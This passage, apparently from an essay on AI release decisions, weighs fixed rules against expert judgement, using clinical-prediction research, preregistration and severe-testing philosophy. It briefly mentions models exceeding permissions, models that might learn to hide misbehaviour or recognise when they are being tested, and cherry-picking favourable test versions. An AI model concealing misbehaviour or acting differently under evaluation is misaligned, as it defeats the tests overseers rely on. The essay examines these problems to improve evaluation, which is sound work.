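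The imitation formulas help explain why fixed rules do better than judges. They use nothing that the judges did not already put into their judgements, yet they are more accurate. This is probably because people weigh the same evidence differently from one case to the next, perhaps because of their mood or what they have just read, while a formula always weighs it the same way. The judges' particular weights seem to have added very little, since random weights did about as well. Dawes wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and the judges did know which factors mattered and in which direction.

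A release committee could easily have the same problem. Suppose two models, tested six months apart, have identical results, with a few successful jailbreaks and a few unauthorised actions. The committee releases the first. Just before it considers the second, another company's agent causes a scandal by exceeding its permissions, and the committee holds the second model back. The committee may have learned something about the danger from the scandal, in which case the first release looks doubtful. If it learned nothing, it has held back a model it would have released had the scandal not happened.

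### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument against relying entirely on a formula. Suppose a formula gives an 84% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. If we then learned that he had broken his leg and was in a hip cast, nobody would stick with the 84%. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many rare facts like this, and together they may affect quite a lot of cases.

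In an equivalent case for AI, a model passes its hacking test, but on the morning of the release an engineer finds that a software fault sent all 400 test requests to the previous model. The score gives no information about the new model, so a company would be foolish to release it because of that score, even if its rule requires nothing else.

Experts see too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to show why this matters. Suppose an expert and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree about 20 of them. They are right equally often on the other 80, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If the formula gets ten more predictions right overall, it must have been right in 15 of the disagreements and the expert in 5. If they get the same number right, the expert was right in half of the disagreements and could have done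 as well by tossing a coin. Since experts almost never get more right than the formula, their departures from it cannot usually be improvements.

This evidence is indirect, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. In many disagreements with the formula, the expert has weighed the usual facts inconsistently and hasn't noticed anything special. Deliberate overrides might be right more often than not, but the other disagreements could hide this. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that experts might do best to follow the formula unless they have a strong reason to depart from it.

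The professor's cast meets that standard because anyone can see it and everyone agrees on how it affects a person's movements. The misdirected test requests are similar, because the company can check its logs and the consequence is obvious. By contrast, if a model fails a test, an executive might want to release it anyway because its users are "mostly professionals". That may be true, but it is hard to establish how many are, and harder to say how much that lowers the risk.

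Counting correct overrides also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose a harmful release would do 99 times as much harm as a sound release would do good, so that a model should be released only if its chance of causing harm is below 1%. An expert who blocks ten models that passed their tests then does far more good than harm, even if only one of the ten would have been harmful. Releasing ten models that failed does far more harm than good if one of them is harmful, even though the expert was right about the other nine.

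### Do release decisions resemble the cases studied?

The argument for using a rule at release can be written as follows:

1. A rule combines evidence at least as well as experts do.
2. Release decisions resemble the cases in which researchers found this.
3. So a rule should decide whether to release a model.

The studies support the first premise well, at least for predictions about people. The second is much more doubtful.

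The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied people who are very good at their jobs, such as fire commanders. Despite their opposing views, they agreed after several years of work that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse may well be right, because collapsing buildings give warning signs and the commander has seen many fires. By contrast, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. People feel confident in both situations, so confidence is a poor sign of being right.

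The ellipse study in Dawes's table fits this account. Judges estimated each ellipse's value, which the researchers had calculated from its size, shape and shade, and the researchers told them the correct answer after every attempt. These judges did far better than those in any of the other studies, although an artificial task with a fixed answer was probably easier anyway.

Release decisions meet neither condition well. A company releases only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last in ways that may change what the warning signs mean. Serious harm may appear months after release or not at all, and a company that wrongly holds a model back gets little evidence of its mistake. Feedback can also be misleading. If experts judge a model dangerous, the company adds safeguards, and nothing goes wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous.

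Expert judgement is much better suited to some parts of the decision than to others. A security specialist who thinks an attack will work can run it and find out within minutes, and may have done so thousands of times. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts often do not notice where this kind of skill ends. The same specialist may have no special ability to predict how many criminals would use the attack, or whether companies would fix the flaw first.

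Calculating the weights in a formula also requires feedback. According to Dawes, calculated weights start to beat equal weights only when there are about 15 or 20 past cases for each factor. A release rule with six factors would therefore need 90 to 120 past releases with known outcomes, and most of them would involve models too old to be a good guide.

Equal weights avoid this problem, and Dawes recommended them for situations where nobody can measure the outcome. But someone still has to know whether each factor counts for or against release. This is easy for most factors. For example, a model that resists more jailbreaks is safer, other things being equal. It may not be easy for signs of misbehaviour, because if fewer incidents always counted as better, a model that had learned to hide them would score highest. METR raised the possibility that successors to GPT-5.6 Sol could learn to do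 this.

Release decisions also differ from choices such as university admissions, where a good ranking is enough to find the best 20 applicants for 20 places. A ranking could show that a company's new model is safer than its last one without showing that either should be on sale. When critics complained that Dawes's measure of accuracy ignored that some mistakes are worse than others, he replied that most social choices are comparative, as admissions are. The critics would have been right to press their complaint about release decisions.

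So the argument does not establish that a rule should decide alone, but the same facts weaken the case for relying on experts at least as much. If there have been too few releases to fit a formula, there have also been too few for anyone to learn from experience which models are safe. Kahneman and Klein concluded that formulas tend to beat people when cues are weak, because formulas use the cues consistently. Experts are probably most useful for choosing the factors, judging the parts they can check, and noticing when a factor no longer means what it used to. There is much less reason to trust their overall impression of whether a model is safe.

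### How well people judge AI from experience

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested how well developers judge AI's effect on their own work. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing faults and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI on each task.

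Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%.

Outsiders with relevant expertise did even worse. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, although the researchers had described the study to them in detail and given them an incentive to be accurate.

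The slowdown is a poor guide to today's tools, which are much more capable. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying it to other settings, since these developers knew their projects unusually well. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more worrying, because better tools do not obviously make such a gap easier to notice. Despite plenty of practice, the developers lacked the feedback that would have corrected them, because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Anthropic's employees were in a similar position when the company surveyed them about Claude Opus 4.6.

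The trial shows that experts can be wrong by a wide margin about something they have just experienced. It does not show that they always overestimate AI, and an error in either direction could lead to a worse release decision.

### Commercial interest

METR paid the developers in its trial by the hour, and they had no obvious reason to want AI to look good. People who work for an AI company often do, because they may own shares in it, have spent a year on the model, or not want to be the person who delays the launch.

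Averaging several experts' estimates reduces the effect of inconsistency, but it does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose the real chance that a model will cause serious harm is 6%. Sixteen employees each estimate it, and their errors are typically about 4 percentage points in either direction. If these errors are independent, the average will typically be only about 1 point out, because too-high and too-low guesses cancel. Now suppose that optimism also lowers every estimate by 4 points. The average will be close to 2%, and asking another hundred employees will make the company more confident in that figure without correcting it.

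A rule fixed in advance only limits the effect of this interest, because someone at the company still chooses the factors and the pass mark.

Interests can also favour holding a model back. A safety team may fear blame for a disaster much more than blame for a lost sale, and a company might exaggerate a model's powers because seeming dangerous is good publicity. A company therefore cannot correct for commercial interest by assuming that its experts are always too optimistic by the same amount.

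### What structured elicitation can repair

Structured elicitation is a way of collecting expert judgements without relying on the group to reach agreement. The experts answer precise questions separately, usually with numbers. Someone then combines the answers by a method chosen beforehand and later scores them against what happened.

Asking precise questions means separating fact from value, as a 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver shows. The city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they expected to be better at stopping an attacker from firing back. Civil liberties groups and others objected that these bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them, and the experts ended up arguing about policy.

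Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet. The policymakers said it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and not endanger bystanders. The researchers then asked ballistics experts how well each bullet met each aim, but not which one the police should use. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so the researchers weighted the aims equally. The bullet chosen this way was better at stopping attackers than the existing one and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were worse overall than some other bullet, and that any weighting would have chosen one of those eight. Much of the gain therefore came from asking the policymakers about their aims and the experts about the bullets.

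An AI company could ask security specialists how often a model exceeds its permissions, and ask the people responsible for the release how many abandoned tasks are worth accepting to prevent one such case. The specialists' answers would then be useful even to someone who disagrees with the company about the trade-off.

The experts should also write down their estimates before they talk. If the head of the team speaks first, the others may move towards that view, and their agreement is then worth much less than it seems. Suppose each expert's estimate has the same typical error, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5. The average of n estimates then has a variance of

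0.5 + 0.5/n

times that of a single estimate. For 16 experts this is about 0.53. Since the average of two fully independent experts would have a variance of 0.5, the 16 are worth slightly less than two independent people. Discussion is still useful after the first estimates, because one expert may know something that the others don't. In the Delphi method, the experts see each other's answers and can then revise their own.

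People may also keep quiet about problems once a company has committed to a launch date. Klein's "premortem" is a quick way to get them to speak. The team imagines that the release has been a disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Someone reluctant to oppose the launch may be willing to give a good reason why it could fail when the failure is imaginary.

Scoring gives experts some of the feedback they lack. A common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability an expert gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An expert who gives a jailbreak a 10% chance scores 0.01 if nobody finds one and 0.81 if somebody does. Lower scores are better, and over many questions experts do best by stating the probability they believe. Dawes similarly advised clinicians to record their predictions in advance, so that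 they could not remember only the successes.

Because nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in time for it to be useful, a company can instead test its experts on questions that will be answered within weeks, such as whether outside attackers will get past a safeguard in the first 30 days, or how many users will report that an agent ignored an instruction. It can then give more weight to the experts who do well. This would at least identify people with poor judgement about the model. A good score is weaker evidence about the forecasts that matter most, because someone who is good at predicting jailbreaks may still be bad at predicting disasters.

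None of these steps corrects a bias that all the experts share. To do that, the company needs to get some estimates from people who gain nothing from the launch, and publish them separately before averaging them with its own. If the insiders put the risk at 2% and the outsiders at 8%, an average of 5% would hide the gap between the two groups, which is the most useful finding of the exercise.

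## The case from philosophy of science for fixing the method in advance

Several of these repairs, such as writing down estimates before a discussion, work by making people commit themselves before they know the answer. Philosophers of science have a general argument for working this way:

1. A result supports a claim only if the test could have gone against the claim.
2. People who choose the test, or decide how to read it, after seeing the data can usually avoid an unfavourable result.
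3. So they should fix the method before they see the data.

### Claims that rule something out

The first premise comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case, although he had never seen the child, and said that his "thousandfold experience" made him sure.

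Popper came to see this ease as a weakness. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save it. Adler could say that feelings of inferiority drove the first man to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. No behaviour would have counted against the theory. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and again at night. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been wrong.

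Popper defines a falsifiable theory in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. The theory must clearly divide all possible statements reporting particular observations into those it rules out and those it permits, and it must rule out at least one. Popper calls the statements it rules out its potential falsifiers.

The claim that a model is "safe enough" cannot be falsified until someone says what would count as unsafe. If the model helps with an attack, its developers can reply that the attacker would have managed anyway. A claim that the model gives usable help on fewer than 1% of a certain kind of request can be falsified. Popper added that researchers have to agree "beforehand" on what would refute a theory, because otherwise they will interpret each observation in light of the theory they are testing.

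### Ways to escape a bad result

Determined defenders can protect even a falsifiable claim from any test result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains this with the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that scientists often cannot test a theory on its own. A company that predicts how its model will do on a hacking test also has to assume that the software worked and that the graders understood their instructions. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the company can blame the software or the graders and keep its original claim about the model.

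Popper conceded that nobody can tell from a theory's wording alone whether it is falsifiable, because that also depends on how its defenders respond when evidence contradicts it. He therefore proposed rules for how they should respond. The table applies his rules to a company whose model has failed a test.

| Way to save the claim | What the company might say | Popper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add an assumption | The requests were badly worded | Accept the assumption only if it makes the claim easier to refute |
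| Change a definition | "Usable help" now means a complete, working attack | Treat the claim as a new one and test it again |
| Doubt the observer | The graders were too strict | Reject a repeatable result only because of another experiment |
| Appeal to a future explanation | Someone will work out why this failure is harmless | Ignore the promise until the explanation exists |

Astronomers followed the rule about added assumptions when Uranus did not move as Newton's laws predicted. They assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. The assumption saved Newton's laws, but it could easily have been proved wrong. Philip Gosse, who believed that God had created the world in 4004 BC, made an assumption that could not be proved wrong. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre*, he explained fossils that seemed much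 older by proposing that God had created them along with everything else.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his account of science on this difference. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, he thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of laws they refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions they may revise. A programme is progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. An ad hoc rescue, in this sense, is a change that saves a theory without producing any new prediction that could fail.

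Lakatos was more lenient than Popper is on a simple reading, because he held that a research programme can survive many failed predictions. But Allan points out in *Imre Lakatos* that, on this view, one has to know a theory's history to judge whether it is scientific. Judging a safety test that a company has revised likewise requires knowing the test's history.

Suppose the developers blame their model's failure on the wording of the 400 hacking requests. If they are right, the model should pass on 400 new requests with clearer wording, and an older model that failed on the original wording should improve too. If they test both predictions and find them true, they have good reason to blame the wording. But if they only delete the requests that the model failed and recount, they have made an ad hoc rescue. The published score could be the same either way, so an outsider would need the history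 of the test to know which they did.

### How much a pass is worth

Popper's rules help people decide when to give up a claim, but a company also needs to know when it can rely on one. Popper offers little help with this because he held that passing tests never makes a theory even probably true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has tried to explain when passing a test justifies relying on a claim.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) argues that, at a minimum, people have no evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it could be false. Data that agree with the claim are worthless as evidence if the method was practically guaranteed to produce that agreement. She also argues that a result is evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has survived a test highly capable of finding flaws in it.

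*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives the formal definition, which Mayo developed with Aris Spanos. A claim passes a severe test if:

1. the data agree with the claim, and
2. if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well.

Suppose the model gives usable help with three of the 400 hacking requests, and the company claims that its failure rate is below 2%. If the rate were 2%, the model would have failed more than three times in 96% of such tests, so the claim has passed a severe test. If the rate were 1%, the model would have failed more than three times in only 57% of such tests, so the same result is a weak test of the claim that the rate is below 1%. A test's severity therefore depends on the claim and the result. How severe a test has to be before a company relies on it depends on how much harm an error would cause, which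 is the problem of inductive risk again.

Mayo also distinguishes between a claim being well tested and being probable. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they properly tested for it, around 2012. METR drew much the same distinction when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found the report's evidence for it too weak.

### Ten versions of one safety test

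Suppose a company has ten versions of a safety test, which differ in layout, wording and scoring. An unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one version, and a safe model has a 90% chance. The company runs all ten and reports a version that the model passed. If the results are independent, an unsafe model fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its chance of passing at least one is therefore

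1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

In Mayo's terms, a version of the test chosen beforehand would have had an 80% chance of catching an unsafe model, while the company's actual procedure had only an 11% chance. The published result looks the same in both cases because readers see only one test and one pass.

Suppose those readers thought beforehand that the model was as likely to be safe as unsafe. After a pass on a version chosen in advance, they should put the chance that it is safe at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After a pass that the company picked from ten versions, they should put it at only about 53%, because almost any model would pass at least one of the ten.

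Mayo compares this kind of selection to a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. Unlike the Texan, a company might do this without realising it. Its staff might notice that the version of the test that the system passed has a clearer layout than the others, and sincerely conclude that it was the best test all along.

The 89% figure depends on the versions giving independent results. Ten layouts of the same questions probably don't, because a model that fails one is likely to fail the rest. If all ten always gave the same result, the chance would still be 20%. For a real set of tests, it would usually be between the two.

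Running ten versions of the test is a good idea if the company reports them all. An unsafe model would pass about two on average and a safe one about nine, so readers could usually tell whether the model was safe. The company could also announce beforehand that it requires seven passes out of ten. The table compares the three procedures.

| Procedure | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
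| Choose one version beforehand | 20% | 90% |
| Run ten and report a pass | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| Announce beforehand that seven of ten must pass | 0.09% | 98.7% |

The third procedure makes both kinds of error much rarer than a single test does, although its advantage also shrinks if the versions share flaws.

### What happened when researchers declared their plans

Researchers who preregister a study record what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see the results. Medicine and psychology offer some evidence about how much preregistration matters, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI releases.

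In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered the outcomes of all the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

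Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. Newer trials might have compared their drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, which makes a benefit harder to show, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Drug companies contributed money or medicine to 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have made favourable results more common. Journals prefer to publish successes, but nearly all trials of this size get published. Better ordinary care is an explanation that is harder to dismiss, because a new drug has less to add if patients are already doing well. Another possible explanation is that the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

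Registration began for all the trials at once, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of other changes around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that it caused the drop. They also counted a trial as registered if it was registered at any time before publication. Eighteen of the 25 were first funded before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many of the teams presumably registered after their trials had started.

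The later trials contain better evidence for the second premise, since this evidence does not depend on any comparison with the years before 2000. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one they had declared. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half the trials could have reported a success.

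In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers with 71 registered reports. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Of the ordinary papers, 96% confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in those papers were true, the studies would still have needed a 96% chance of detecting a true effect, and few psychology studies are large enough for that. But the gap does not isolate the effect of fixing a plan, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses or to repeat findings they doubt. The journal's promise to publish also removes the temptation to withhold negative results, which Scheel and colleagues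 list as one plausible cause of the gap, alongside fewer false positives.

Ordinary preregistration, where nobody has to approve the plan, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* reports that preregistered studies in psychology typically had larger samples than others. But it found no robust evidence that preregistration stops researchers from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want, or from presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as a prediction. This may be because a plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the final paper. An AI company that files its test plan privately could have the same problem.

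### What an early plan cannot do

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) object that fixing a bad test early does not make it a good one. They reject the strong case for preregistration, which is that it solves statistical problems, such as the growing chance of a false positive when researchers run many tests. They also reject the weak case, which is that it encourages researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that the value of a statistical test depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that there is little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

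Choosing a test in advance does not make it valid. A company could preregister a test that rewards a model for refusing every conversation about suicide, follow the plan, and still learn almost nothing about the model's safety. Suppose an unsafe model has an 80% chance of passing a badly designed test and a safe model has a 90% chance. Someone who initially thought the model had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that estimate to only about 53% after a pass, even though the company chose the test in advance. They would learn about as little from a pass on a much better test if the company had tried ten versions of it and picked which result to report.

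A company can make both mistakes at once, so the objection gives it no reason to choose its test afterwards. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019), a reply to an earlier draft, accordingly defends preregistration as "harm reduction". Lakens (2025), in *Preregistration*, also quotes Szollosi and colleagues' claim that theories "dictate what comparisons are necessary". If a theory of AI safety were good enough to do this, a company would have no versions of the test to choose between. Nobody has such a theory, so the company still has a choice that it can misuse.

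Another objection is that no plan can include a danger that nobody has thought of. If experts discover during unplanned testing that a model can take over a hardened operating system, it would be absurd to ignore this because it was missing from the plan. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend take this kind of objection much further. But the argument for fixing a method does not require ignoring the discovery. Mayo allows that people can sometimes use the same data to arrive at a claim and to test it severely. Here the experts can also get new data by running the attack again.

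A reassuring result is harder to accept if nobody planned to test for it. Suppose a model fails its planned test, but the company notices that it did very well on requests in French. With enough languages, topics and lengths of conversation to look through, the company will usually find some group of requests on which the model did well by chance. It should therefore test this finding on new requests before relying on it. Testers who want to stop a release need the same caution, since they can also search until they find something alarming, and no model could pass if any failure, however trivial, were enough to show that it is unsafe.

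Finally, people can have good reasons to depart from a plan. The company whose software sent all 400 requests to the wrong model should repeat its test. In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues defend preregistration because it makes clear which parts of a study the researchers planned, but they acknowledge that reporting both the plan and what happened takes "good judgment".

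The company can make this judgement easier to check by publishing the results under both the original plan and the new one, and by saying whether the people who made the change had already seen the scores. METR did something similar when it published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, although its standard rule required only one.

A company should also look for errors in both reassuring and worrying results. In its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have done this by planning to recheck a random sample of all the answers, instead of only the worrying ones.

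### How far the argument reaches

The argument establishes that a company should declare its choices in advance and disclose any departure from them, which is slightly weaker than the conclusion that people must always fix their method before seeing the data. A pass picked from ten versions is misleading because readers cannot tell how easily an unsafe model could have produced it. If the company publishes all ten results, they can tell, even if it never announced a plan. But readers also need to know that there were only ten, and the simplest way to show this is for the company to list its tests before running them.

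This argument doesn't require a single test to decide, and Mayo's account favours several. She describes weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip to Britain. All three show that she has gained at least four pounds, and none shows any change in the weight of three books she uses as a check. Each scale could be wrong, but it would be a strange coincidence if all of them were wrong only about her, so her conclusion is more reliable than any single reading. Different kinds of safety test can support each other in the same way, if they don't share a flaw.

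Mayo jokes that only an evil demon could make the scales give wrong readings just when she does not know the true weight. Evaluation awareness in AI models could have much the same effect, so agreement among tests would be weaker evidence than agreement among the scales.

The argument also leaves open whether a rule or a person should make the decision. A board could weigh several results without a pass mark and still meet the argument's requirements, if it wrote down beforehand what evidence it would consider and what findings would lead it to withhold the model. It could even release a model that failed a test, as long as it published the result and its reasons for overriding it.

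## The case from philosophy of science against a single method

A company may agree that it should declare its method in advance but not know which one to choose. Several philosophers of science have argued that no single method suits every question, and Paul Feyerabend argued that whatever rules scientists follow, they sometimes need to break them. These philosophers were writing about how scientists choose theories, which differs in important ways from deciding whether to release an AI system.

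### Shared criteria, different choices

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay from 1977, lists five features of a good scientific theory. It should be accurate, which means that its consequences agree with observations. It should be consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the facts that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected. Finally, it should be fruitful, leading scientists to new discoveries. His argument runs:

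1. Scientists share these criteria.
2. Each criterion is imprecise, and the criteria often conflict.
3. Nothing else that scientists share settles how to apply the criteria or how much weight to give each one.
4. So two competent scientists can have the same evidence and the same criteria, choose different theories, and both be reasonable.

Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary earth to explain why stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either system, but to explain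 the general pattern of the planets' movements, Copernicus needed only one circle for each planet, while Ptolemy needed two.

Kuhn concluded that the criteria for choosing between scientific theories work as values, which guide a choice without determining it. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, calls this the "no unique algorithm" thesis. The thesis fits OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra well, because two people could agree about how often the model exceeded its permissions or gave up on tasks and still disagree about whether to release it.

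The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that Kuhn had generalised too quickly from the vaguest criteria. People may argue about what makes a theory simple, but whether it contradicts itself usually has a definite answer. Criteria can also eliminate bad theories even when they cannot identify the best one. If scientists have five theories and their shared criteria rule out three, they disagree only about the remaining two. Laudan also thought scientists need reasons for the weights they assign. Someone who gives great weight to one of a theory's successes should be able to explain why it is good evidence for the theory.

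Laudan's reply suggests that a company can write firm rules for clear cases even if it cannot write them for every case. A model that gives a working attack to anyone who asks fails under any reasonable weighting of the criteria. Judgement is then needed only for models that do well on some criteria and badly on others.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, objects to the word "values". In his seminar notes, *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (University of Pittsburgh, 2011), he argues that people choose their values, whereas scientists have factual reasons for their criteria. For example, they want consistent theories because an inconsistent theory cannot be true. He compares science with a cult that has an elaborate doctrine. The cult's members also have stable values that are vague and sometimes conflict, and they give reasons in their endless disputes. Kuhn's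 account fits them too, so Norton thinks it leaves out whatever makes science successful. He admits that simplicity is a harder case, because it is unclear why a simple theory should be more likely to be true.

Norton's chapter *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* explains why the label matters. If two people disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, but they can hold opposite values without either being wrong. Release decisions involve both kinds of disagreement. Kuhn's conclusion seems right for the trade-off between abandoned tasks and unauthorised actions, but not for whether a jailbreak test predicts real attacks. That is a factual question, and a committee member who ignores the evidence on it is making a mistake.

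### Galileo and the tower

In *Against Method*, first published in 1975, Feyerabend (1993) goes further than Kuhn. He claims that scientists have broken every rule of method at some point, and that they had to do so to make progress. He thinks that for any rule, there are circumstances in which scientists should ignore it or even do the opposite. This includes the rule against ad hoc rescues, a rule that Popper and Lakatos considered very important.

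Feyerabend's main example is Galileo's defence of Copernicus. Supporters of a stationary earth had a good argument against Copernicus. A stone dropped from a tower lands at the tower's foot. If the earth were turning, they said, the tower would move a long way while the stone was in the air, so the stone should land far behind it. If scientists must give up theories that conflict with observation, Galileo should have given up Copernicus's.

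Galileo instead reinterpreted the observation by proposing that the stone shares the earth's motion, so that we see only how it moves relative to the tower. This is correct, but the idea was new and abstract, and Feyerabend argues that Galileo presented it so cleverly that people failed to notice how much he had changed. Galileo also relied on the telescope, although he had no theory of why it should give a true picture of the sky. The first telescopic observations were blurred, contradicted one another, and conflicted with what people saw with the naked eye. Scientists found good independent arguments for Galileo's view only later, and they did so partly because he had refused to give it up.

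Feyerabend wanted to show that every method has limits, not to replace the old rules with new ones. People often take his best-known phrase, "anything goes", as advice to do whatever they like, but he called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history" and said it was not a principle he held. He meant that someone who insists on a rule without exceptions will find that only an empty rule fits everything good scientists have done.

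One reply to Feyerabend is that we remember Galileo because he was right. Philip Gosse also protected his theory from the evidence, by claiming that God had created the fossils, and he was wrong. Suppose 100 scientists each hold on to a theory that the evidence seems to refute, and three turn out to be right. Those three may make great discoveries they could not have made otherwise, but someone who has to bet on one of the 100 should still expect to lose. Feyerabend's examples are therefore much better evidence that every rule has exceptions than that rules are useless. Defenders of fixed tests can accept that rules have exceptions, since they don't think a company should stand by a test whose requests all went to the wrong model.

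Feyerabend has a better argument for using several theories at once. Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, contradicts the older form of the second law of thermodynamics. Feyerabend suspects that scientists would have dismissed it as an oddity if they hadn't had a rival theory, which explained heat as the movement of molecules. Some evidence against a theory is hard to find until people have an alternative in mind. Similarly, testers who assume that a model behaves well because it is safe have little reason to search its reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but testers who suspect evaluation awareness will look for them. This is a good reason for a company to employ testers with different theories of what could go wrong, which it can do without giving up its fixed tests.

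### Skill, local facts and narrow proofs

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that skilled people know more than they can put into words. He described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs and suspects that the experts are inventing what they discuss. After a few weeks of watching and listening, the student begins to see the lungs, and then the signs of disease. No textbook could have replaced this training. If assessing an AI system is a similar skill, a written rule will leave out part of what a good assessor knows.

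One reply to Polanyi is that people can test a skill even if nobody can describe it. A hospital can give a radiologist 200 X-rays from patients whose illnesses it already knows and count the correct diagnoses. Polanyi's argument is therefore no reason to trust an assessor without a track record. Radiologists can build a track record because they often find out what was wrong with the patient, but people who judge the risk of a catastrophe rarely get such feedback. Feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. A company can also include experts' impressions in a fixed method, as one researcher did by using doctors' opinions in a scale for predicting recovery from schizophrenia.

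Norton argues that facts about a particular subject justify inductive inferences, and that no universal rule does. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can reasonably conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature. A chemist who melts a few samples of wax at 91°C should not conclude that all wax melts at 91°C, although the reasoning has the same form. The inferences differ because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

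Critics object that we know such facts only through earlier inductions, which need further facts to support them, and so on. Norton replies that inductions can support one another, as the stones of an arch do. Whether or not this answer works, inferring a failure rate below 1% from 300 clean runs also depends on facts about the model. Those facts may hold for a simple spam filter but not for a model that recognises when it is being tested. A company should therefore state the assumptions its test depends on, and stop relying on the test if they turn out to be false. It can keep using fixed tests where the facts support them.

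Nancy Cartwright distinguishes methods that clinch a conclusion from methods that only vouch for it. If the assumptions behind a clinching method are true, a positive result proves the conclusion, but the conclusion is narrow. Vouching methods support broader conclusions without proving them. A well-run randomised trial can clinch the claim that a policy worked for the people in the trial, but not that it will work elsewhere. In the 1980s, a trial in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state, with disappointing results, partly because it did not have enough qualified teachers or classrooms. To foresee this, officials needed evidence about California, which a trial in Tennessee could not provide.

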